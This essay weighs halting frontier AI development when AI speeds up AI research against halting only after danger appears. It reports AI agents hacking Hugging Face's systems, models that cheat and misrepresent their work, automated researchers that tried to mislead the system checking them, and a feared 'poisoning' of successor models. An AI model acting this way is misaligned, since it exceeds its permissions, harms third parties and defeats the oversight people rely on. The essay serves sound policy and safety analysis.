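# Halting AI development when AI speeds up AI research, or only after danger appears

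## Background: how AI speeds up AI research, and what could trigger a halt

Frontier AI development is the work of building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies do this work, and they increasingly use their current models to help build the next ones. Some people who worry about the risks of AI propose to stop or sharply restrict frontier development once this practice makes AI research substantially faster. This would be a *pre-emptive halt*, which starts at a milestone in the automation of AI research, before anyone has observed harm. The alternative is a *reactive halt*, which starts when people observe danger, either because of an incident in the world or because a model shows a dangerous capability in testing.

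The two sides disagree mainly about when to stop. Supporters of halting when AI speeds up AI research think progress could become so fast that a halt ordered after the first clear danger would come too late. Critics answer that nobody can measure the speed of research well enough to use it as a trigger, and that neither companies nor governments will accept the losses from stopping before something has visibly gone wrong.

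Whether to halt AI development was a hypothetical question for decades, but it became practical in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's Claude models write more than 80 per cent of its new code, and called for the world to have the option of pausing. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several AI executives joined a public call to slow down that same month, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). But Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that he did not consider Anthropic's appeal a genuine call to slow down.

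### The work of building a model, and the parts AI now does

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. She writes code to prepare the data, trains a few small models with and without the change, and compares their scores. If the change improves the scores, she argues for including it in the main training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the internal settings of a very large model over what can be three months or more. Her colleagues monitor the run for faults, then test the finished model for ability and safety. OpenAI describes the process as a chain in which a failure at any step can delay the whole process.

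Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides AI research and development (R&D) into six kinds of work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026): deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. (O\*NET is a catalogue of the tasks that make up American occupations.) The paper lists more than sixty tasks within these six kinds and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves.

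AI does the most in the building stage, where engineers at Anthropic now largely direct and review code that Claude writes. It also does well at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speedup, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. In the running stage, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now troubleshoot the research infrastructure. OpenAI reports that fewer staff now attend the office hours held to help each other fix broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them.

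AI is weakest at choosing what to do. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce. Anthropic tested judgement more directly by collecting 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing Claude the work up to that point, and asking what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's step 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice was poor. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' step only about 20 per cent of the time.

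A third experiment falls between execution and judgement. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers working for a week closed about 23 per cent. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

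Current systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to step in (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic does not count Claude as fully autonomous in any part of its research that the company measures.

### Task share, uplift and research speedup

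Public discussion of AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of building better AI, conflates three quantities that can differ greatly. The first is the share of tasks that AI does. The second is *uplift*, which is how much more a researcher or engineer produces with AI help. The third, *research speedup*, matters most for a halt. It is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI help. A research speedup of 2x means one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two.

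A high share of AI-written code does not imply a high gain in productivity. An engineer is not ten times as productive when AI writes nine in ten lines of her code, because she still has to explain the task, read the result and find the mistakes. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done, and counting the time a person would have needed for it as a gain in output overstates the benefit. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which nobody would have spent on it.

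Nor does a high uplift imply a high research speedup. Consider a project that takes ten weeks: three weeks of coding, two weeks of thinking and analysis, and five weeks of waiting for experiments to finish on chips that other teams are also using. Now AI makes coding three times as fast. The three weeks shrink to one and everything else stays the same, so the project takes eight weeks. Uplift in coding is 3x, while the project runs only 10/8, or 1.25 times, as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, seven weeks would remain, and the speedup could not exceed about 1.4x. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

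1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster, and the untouched part sets a ceiling. Anthropic has met the effect in practice: once Claude began to produce code in bulk, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

The ten-week example is too rigid in one respect. It assumes that faster staff can do nothing about the five weeks of waiting, when in fact they could design smaller experiments, or choose them with more care. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* allows for this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats progress in AI research as a product of two inputs, the speed of the staff (*L*) and the computing power available for experiments (*C*), each relative to its present level:

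research progress ≈ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

If AI made all staff four times as fast at everything they do, and computing power stayed the same, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better research and one third to bigger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. Overall progress would therefore speed up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x. On the same assumptions, a 2x speedup would require staff to work about 5.3 times as fast.

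Redwood Research says clearly that these exponents are guesses. It finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order, and with those values the fourfold gain yields about 1.3x to 2.1x. The underlying disagreement is over whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder. If they can, very fast AI researchers would produce very fast progress, but if they cannot, something like the ceiling in the ten-week example applies, however good the AI becomes.

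### Recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff

*Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next. People use the term in very different senses, and METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, highlights this as a source of confusion. Fortune reports that some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to model improvement, while others reserve it for a process that AI carries out alone.

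AI can contribute to AI research to varying degrees. At the low end, engineers use the current model to write some of the code for the next, which John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says they have done for years. Further along, AI handles whole research sub-tasks while people set the direction. At the far end is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human involved. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 expected AI to move gradually from programming aid to autonomous researcher. A rule that said only "stop at recursive self-improvement" would not make clear when to stop, because the term has several meanings. On the loosest meaning, the industry passed that point years ago, while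 Anthropic said in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

A *fast takeoff* is a period in which the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Many writers call this an intelligence explosion, after an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1966. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe how better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI. If AI systems matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

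Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on whether that growing workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, holds steady if *r* equals 1, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

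Those conditions are demanding, and the estimates rest on limited historical data. Experiments need computing power, and if they need proportionally more of it as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software research alone could not produce a takeoff. Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Training runs take months, whether people or AI systems plan them. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that frictions like these will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential, even with AI models at the core of development. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

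### Triggers, lag and the order of events

A *trigger* is a stated condition that is meant to start a halt once it is met. It could be a share of research tasks done by AI, a measured research speedup, a test result or an accident. Anthropic says a credible pause also needs a condition for lifting it and someone to judge whether either condition has been met.

Before development stops, somebody has to notice that the trigger condition has been met, persuade others that the evidence is sound, and order the stop, and the companies then have to comply. *Lag* is the time between the condition being met and development stopping. It matters more as research gets faster. If research is twice as fast, a six-month lag allows as much progress as a year at the old pace.

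The timeline below shows the order of events that supporters of a pre-emptive halt have in mind, and the halt that could start at each point.

| Event | What has happened | Halt that could start here |
|---|---|---|
| Automation milestone | AI systems do a stated share of the work of AI research | Pre-emptive, with a trigger based on tasks |
| Acceleration | AI capabilities advance clearly faster than they would without AI help | Pre-emptive, with a trigger based on research speedup |
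| Dangerous capability | A model shows in testing that it could do serious damage | Reactive, with a trigger based on test results |
| Harm | An AI system does damage in the world | Reactive, with a trigger based on incidents |

The two sides disagree about how much time separates the rows. If years pass between a dangerous capability and serious harm, a reactive halt has time to work even with a long lag. If a fast takeoff compresses the last three rows into a few months, a reactive halt works only if its lag is even shorter, while a pre-emptive halt gains the time between the milestone and the danger.

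Events may not follow this order. Frictions could prevent the acceleration, and a halt at the automation milestone would then stop a technology that was not about to accelerate out of control. Danger can also come before automation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August the company found preliminary evidence that its newest model might have critical hacking abilities, while people there were still setting the research priorities and deciding which results to pursue. In hacking, at least, events in the table's lower rows began to occur before AI had taken over the research described in the first row.

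## The case for halting at a research automation milestone

Some dangers appear before AI takes over AI research, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The case for a pre-emptive halt therefore concerns the most severe dangers, such as people losing control of AI systems altogether. Supporters argue that once AI does much of the work of AI research, progress may become too fast for companies and governments to respond to, and the worst harm may become visible only when nobody can stop it. They expect AI to be able to speed up research before it can do that harm, so they want a halt to start when AI speeds up research.

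Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argue that AI research may become too fast to control, but Amodei rejects a halt. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to highly capable AI, makes the most detailed case for tying a halt to the speed of research. Even Forethought would let a company continue if its protections were strong enough.

### Why the worst harm might come too late to serve as a trigger

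Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) describes how a company could advance very quickly with the chips it already owns if AI systems did its software research, which means finding better algorithms, better data and better ways of using a finished model. Companies also improve their models by using more computing power, but new chips take time and money to get, and competitors can see roughly how many a company has. Rivals and regulators would have no easy way to notice rapid software progress, and competitors who merely suspected it might take more risks to keep up.

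A company's own precautions also take time. Staff have to test new models for dangerous abilities, outside reviewers have to study the results before approving important decisions, and employees who see someone break a safety rule need time to speak up. Forethought expects such procedures to fail if people can't complete them before the models change.

Anthropic has similarly called for the option to pause so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up, as quoted in Scientific American. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. He warns that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

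METR has provided some independent evidence for the speed-up. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff in the autumn of 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI help was much of the reason. That is a large change, but governments can still act within months and have some effect. The argument for a pre-emptive halt holds only if the pace keeps rising, which depends on the conditions Chan and colleagues describe, especially whether experiments need more and more computing power.

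The premise about hidden harm rests mainly on a danger that Forethought calls poisoning. Suppose an AI system with aims its developers did not intend does much of the work to build its successor. It could subtly alter the training so that the next model has the same aims. Nothing would break and no one would get hurt at the time, so there would be no incident to report or damage to estimate. By the time a later, much more capable model showed these aims in its behaviour, people might no longer be able to correct it.

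Theft could also prevent a halt. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the internal settings that training produces, has the model. Forethought argues that if a reckless government stole the weights of a model that was good at AI research, a worldwide pause could become extremely difficult to arrange, even if every company wanted one. The theft might cause no visible damage for months.

There is evidence that developers can miss serious problems in their own models. Amodei writes that incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend. A reactive halt that relied on those tests would therefore not have started.

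But the Hugging Face attack also counts against the premise. Amodei notes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The agents' misbehaviour came to light while the damage was still small, and it prompted OpenAI to pause some of its training, which is how a reactive halt should work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So the attack is a reason to expect some early warning of open misbehaviour, although the warning period may be short. It is much less informative about poisoning, where a model would do its damage while appearing to do good work.

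The case for this milestone also depends on research automation arriving before the dangers that a halt is meant to prevent. Forethought argues that some of the most extreme risks may arise only after AI can significantly accelerate AI progress, because they require AI that far surpasses human experts at persuasion, hacking, strategy, coordination or research. This is plausible for strategy and coordination, which are close to the planning work that current systems do worst. It is less plausible for hacking, where the danger has already begun to appear before research automation. A research automation trigger would therefore need to be combined with triggers for particular dangers that can arrive earlier.

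### Forethought's threshold and warning signs

Forethought wrote its note for companies that already publish rules about when they will stop or add protections, often called responsible scaling policies. The note proposes adding AI-accelerated research to the dangers those rules cover. Forethought calls the note rough and is less confident in it than in its finished work.

The danger threshold is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of given ability used to halve every twelve months, it would now halve every four. After a year, the company could get the same ability with an eighth of the computing power, or use the same chips as if it had eight times as many. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no increase in computing power, except that the company would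 be starting from an extremely capable system. It estimates that AI would have to automate more than 75 per cent of AI research tasks to produce such a gain.

Tripling software progress would give a research speedup of about 2.3x, based on Redwood Research's split of AI progress between better research and bigger training runs.

Forethought proposes that companies pause before that threshold, at either of two warning signs, unless they already have strong protections. One sign is a measured doubling of software progress, meaning that a company makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in eighteen months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the example above, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall to an eighth in eighteen months. The company would measure its progress every two months. The eighteen-month period makes it less likely that a lucky run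 of discoveries causes a mistaken pause. If the cause is unclear, the company would pause anyway while it finds out, using staff surveys and randomised trials in which some employees work with AI and others without it.

The long period also delays the sign. If progress suddenly tripled in speed, an eighteen-month period would contain three years' worth of progress only after nine months at the new speed. By then, the company would have made 27 months' worth of progress since the jump. Forethought offers a faster version for cases where AI is highly likely to be the cause. It requires only one year's worth of progress in six months, so the sign would appear three months after the same jump.

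Because a sudden jump is the most dangerous case, the other warning sign does not rely on past progress. The company would give each new model a set of AI research tasks to do on its own, with the best available tools. Forethought suggests ten tasks and a passing mark of five. The test only needs to be easy enough that any model capable of tripling the pace of research would almost certainly pass; it does not need to measure the speedup. Some harmless models would pass too, so after any pass the company would pause, let a few employees use the model, and measure the effect on their work. If it then decided to continue, it would review the decision monthly for six months and set a new test that would make it pause again.

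Forethought's protections would require the company's security to withstand both a well-resourced government and the company's own AI systems. The company's alignment work, limits on what AI systems can do, and monitoring of them would together have to guarantee that AI was not poisoning development. An outside organisation would have to approve important decisions, including any decision to improve AI rapidly. Forethought puts somewhat less weight on its other measures, which include a speed limit on the company's progress, a governance structure that can put the public interest above shareholders, and a commitment to use more than twice as much computing power running AI on alignment research as on making AI more capable.

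The proposed halt is therefore conditional, and a company with all the main protections could pass both warning signs without stopping. Forethought would also let a company exceed the speed limit if keeping to it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a race, each company might believe its competitors are less cautious, so the exception could cover most situations where the limit would matter.

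METR's estimate for Anthropic comes close to meeting the first warning sign, but it covers all improvement on well-specified tasks, including gains from larger training runs, and compares the pace with the previous year's instead of that of 2020–23. Software progress alone may have less than doubled over that year, or it may already have been faster than the 2020–23 pace when the year began. If the sign had appeared, Forethought's rule would have required a pause unless Anthropic had the protections, which include security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had just found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The fixes are welcome, but they suggest that Anthropic's security did not yet meet Forethought's standard. Anthropic responded with a six-week delay to its next large training run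 and a fourteen-day waiting period, which falls well short of a pause in development.

### A one-month pause and a convention

A company that halts alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Another proposal, in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would have the United States stop frontier development for one month and use the time to negotiate with other countries. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

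The trigger would be a declaration by a panel of leading experts that an intelligence explosion had begun. AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators would guide the panel's decision. Under the proposal, the declaration should come before AI poses a serious risk of taking control, and before any country is so far ahead that others can no longer threaten it. It should also come late enough that political leaders can see the explosion coming and AI systems can help with the negotiations.

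The United States would commit to the pause in advance. Other countries could send delegates to the convention if they verifiably paused too and avoided aggressive acts, such as stealing model weights. Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, on new weapons, on protecting democracy once machines can replace police and soldiers, on ownership of resources in space, and on the rights of digital minds. The United States would probably keep the final say.

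This plan has a political advantage over a rule about software progress. Research accelerates gradually, so on any given day there is little reason to act. A declared threshold would give governments a specific event to prepare for, and researchers and campaigners a reason to draft treaties beforehand. The plan also does little harm if the panel is wrong and no intelligence explosion follows, since the world loses only a month of frontier development.

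But a month is also very little time for the work required. If the takeoff lasted only days or weeks, it could be largely over before the delegates met, unless countries had agreed to stop automatically at the threshold. If it lasted many years, ordinary politics could handle it. The proposal works best for a takeoff that builds up over several months or a few years, which its author thinks most likely. It also assumes that the leading country is well over a month ahead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so the United States could stay ahead through a one-month pause on its own, but repeated extensions would use up the lead. And if the United States ended the month with the most powerful AI, other countries would have few ways to make it keep its promises. Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical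 details would work in practice, and does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

### What would stop, and what would end the halt

A halt is harder to agree to if nobody knows how to end it, and it achieves little if it ends too easily. Two proposals for stopping without waiting for a research milestone are useful comparisons. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI argues for pausing the largest general models now. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty. The institute has long warned that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction.

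| Proposal | What stops | What may continue | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's warning signs | The company's AI development | Limited use of the new model to find out how much it speeds up research | The company adopts the protections, or finds that AI is not speeding up research |
| Forethought's convention | Frontier development in the United States and in countries that join | Use of existing AI, including for the negotiations | One month passes, unless the countries extend it |
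| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Advances in dangerous AI capabilities | Use of current, safe AI applications | AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risks |
| PauseAI's pause | Development of the largest general models | Narrow AI models, and training runs that a regulator approves | Broad technical and democratic agreement that developers can build frontier AI safely |

Forethought's warning signs give a company a way to end its own halt, and so a reason to build the protections before it needs them. But the note only sketches the protections and does not say how a company could show that its monitoring guarantees against poisoning. A company that has stopped earning money from new models would want to accept weak evidence. The requirement for outside approval is therefore important, because without it the company would decide both whether to stop and whether it was safe to start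 again.

PauseAI's condition for resuming is harder to meet too early, but it may never be met, because experts might never reach broad agreement. PauseAI acknowledges the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could grow until all AI development becomes taboo and people permanently lose its benefits. To prevent this, it proposes stating clearly in advance when development should resume. A pause fixed at one month has the opposite problem, because it ends on schedule even if nothing has been solved.

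Ending a halt could also cause the fast takeoff that the halt was meant to prevent. PauseAI discusses the concern that chips would keep improving during a pause. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it would be about 1.7 times as high after a two-year halt. Companies could also have bought more chips in the meantime. AI systems that could already do AI research would then have far more computing power to do it with. PauseAI therefore wants the pause to cover relevant hardware improvements too. For a halt at a research automation milestone, Forethought's speed limit would be another remedy, since a company could resume at a rate it had agreed beforehand instead of as fast as its chips allowed.

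### What people would do with the time

Another objection to stopping early is that safety researchers would have nothing useful to study. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world, and could not deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree. He compares trying to align them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

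Amodei argues that current models, unlike earlier ones, misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can study how it happens and test ways to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment research.

Amodei's point about the usefulness of time supports stopping at a research automation milestone rather than several years earlier. By the time AI can do a large part of AI research, it is also capable enough to show many of the problems that researchers need to solve. But Amodei does not conclude that development should halt. He says that his proposal for "pacing" means giving companies enough time to make models safe while training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly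 because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. His point about time can hold even if he is right that a pause is infeasible.

Automated alignment research could make the time during a halt much more productive. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, teams of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training the model, and wrote it up. Another AI system checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the model for about thirty minutes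 on a single chip, received a score, and tried again.

Each new method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap across the ten behaviours. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and received 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

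The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Anthropic's most striking figure is for deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the 20 per cent is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the 85 per cent is an average of the best results from several runs. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining them.

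Another experiment is closer to what a halt would require. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 per cent. If this works in general, companies could use a weaker model that they understand well to improve a stronger one while holding the stronger one back.

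A halt that allowed safety work would keep most of this benefit. The agents used an existing model and trained only small models in the main experiments, so the work did not require a new frontier model. A complete halt on AI research would lose the benefit when it is most valuable.

But the experiments leave out the failures that matter most to the case for halting. The agents improve scores on tests, so they can only fix behaviour that someone knows how to test for. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures will have no tests because they are new or rare, and that others may show up only when an AI system works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Poisoning would probably have both problems. The agents also cheated in 39 of about 1,600 attempts. In most of these, the agent repeated a training run in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead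 the system checking it. If a more capable model hid its cheating better, it could spoil the safety research that the halt was supposed to make time for.

Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If they are right, the gap between them would grow even if AI sped up both kinds of research equally. This is one of the better arguments for a halt that exempts safety work, because such a halt would let alignment research catch up while capability stood still.

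### Telling safety work from capabilities work

The exemption works only if people can tell the two kinds of research apart, and Forethought has doubts about this. Of the protections, Forethought is least sure of the commitment to spend more computing power on alignment than on capability, partly because alignment might be hard to separate from other work.

The automated research experiments show why it is hard to halt automated capabilities research while letting automated safety research continue, and where it may be possible. The agents read the literature, propose a way of training a model, test it, and build on whatever scores best, a method that would suit capabilities research equally well. If someone replaced the deception tests with programming tests, the same agents would look for ways to make models better at programming. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents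 so that others can align their own models with it, but people could use it for other research too. A company could also spend a halt improving its automated safety researchers and end up with better automated researchers of every kind.

The results of the work are easier to sort than the methods. Chen and colleagues tested whether each new training method damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and rejected methods that did significant damage. A regulator could test for improvements instead, and refuse the exemption to any project that makes models significantly more capable. The regulator would need a more sensitive test than theirs, which could miss a drop of about ten points. The test would also catch only the effects it measured, and a discovery made during safety work could still be useful for capabilities later.

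Companies would also have a strong incentive to stretch the definition of safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism of Anthropic's fourteen-day waiting period, during which the company does not use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. A company has little reason to cheat when it only has to wait fourteen days, but under a halt with no fixed end, reclassifying a project as safety research might be the only way for a team to keep working on it.

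One solution is to list what companies must stop doing instead of what they may continue. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Past that threshold, incentives would encourage companies to move chips and staff into spreading the use of existing AI or making automated research safer. Companies could keep earning money from the models they have, which would make stopping cheaper. Work outside the list would need no special permission. But policymakers would still have to distinguish safety from capability within automated research, because IFP would encourage automated research that makes further automation safer.

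Another paper in Forethought's series on international AI projects proposes restricting AI's ability to do AI research while promoting abilities such as forecasting and ethical reasoning. Its author is uncertain whether this is technically feasible. The restriction would also make automated safety research harder, since that relies on the same ability.

A limit on the size of training runs would be much simpler to check. It would stop companies from training new frontier models but still allow experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, which used single chips and thirty-minute runs. However, it would also allow any number of small experiments on better algorithms, and Forethought's main fear is rapid software progress that needs no additional chips. A company could collect improvements from small experiments during the halt and use them all in its first large training run afterwards.

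To prevent that, someone would have to look at the research itself. Amodei has proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. During a halt, they could read project plans, see which experiments used the company's chips, and ask why a supposed safety project was testing programming ability. AI agents would be producing much of the work faster than people could read it, so the evaluators would probably need AI systems of their own to help.

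## The case for waiting until danger is demonstrated

A halt at a research automation milestone would stop work because of dangers that people expect faster research to cause. Many people who share these worries would prefer a reactive halt, which would begin only once there was evidence of danger and last until developers had dealt with it.

Waiting avoids halting useful work because of a forecast that may be wrong. AI could speed up AI research for years without producing a dangerous model, and a pre-emptive halt would deprive the world of the benefits of those years.

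Outsiders can also check evidence of danger more easily than evidence that AI is speeding up research. If a company reports that its model guided untrained volunteers through a difficult laboratory procedure, another group can repeat the experiment. A claim that AI has doubled the speed of research rests on the company's internal records and on a guess about how its staff would have done without AI. Developers also know what to fix when a danger is specific. If testers can trick a model into giving dangerous advice, the company has to make the model resist those tricks, and the testers can then try again.

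A simple comparison of costs shows when waiting is the better choice. Let *C* be the cost of a halt, *D* the damage if the danger is real and nobody stops in time, *p* the probability that the danger is real, and *q* the probability that a halt ordered after the first evidence still comes in time. Halting now costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if it is not real. If it is, the world pays for a halt anyway, and also suffers *D* when the halt comes too late. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p* × (*C* + (1 − *q*) × *D*), which is less than *C* when

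*p* × (1 − *q*) × *D* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose the danger, if real, would do twenty times as much harm as a halt. If there is a one in ten chance that the danger is real, waiting is better as long as a late halt would work more than 55 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in two, a late halt would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time. People can therefore favour waiting either because they doubt the danger or because they trust governments and companies to react quickly. This calculation favours an early halt by assuming that stopping early removes the danger completely.

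### If-then commitments

The most developed version of this approach is the *if-then commitment*. If an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model until it does. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and make a public case for it, then explained it in detail in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. That December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) proposed which capabilities such commitments should cover. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

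The main example in the September paper is a model that could replace a human expert in advising people on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment has three parts:

1. **The tripwire capability.** This is the ability that makes the protections necessary. In the example, the model could advise someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough to give them a substantial chance (more than 10 per cent, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
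2. **The protections.** The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting this advice. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them.
3. **The pause.** A developer that cannot provide these protections does not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

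Nobody can test for this capability directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to make and release a weapon. Karnofsky suggests giving volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, and comparing those who have the AI model with those who do not. In a cheaper experiment, a human expert plays the part of the AI over a messaging service, which shows researchers where advice helps most. They can then write quick questions to test a model on those points. Testing whether the model can answer biology questions is cheaper still. A model that does badly on this test is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well does not show that a model is close to it.

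As models improve, easy tests stop being reassuring, so the December paper introduces *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could run within a year or so. A model that passes one might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show that it is. Karnofsky therefore thinks the developer should act as though the model may well have the dangerous capability. Commitments can also include a buffer that requires the protections once tests suggest the capability is near.

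Such a commitment is politically easier than an immediate halt. Someone who expects the capability within a year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can support the same rule, because if the sceptic is right, it requires little more than running the tests. The rule also helps companies plan, since one that expects to reach the tripwire in two years knows when its security has to be ready. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one.

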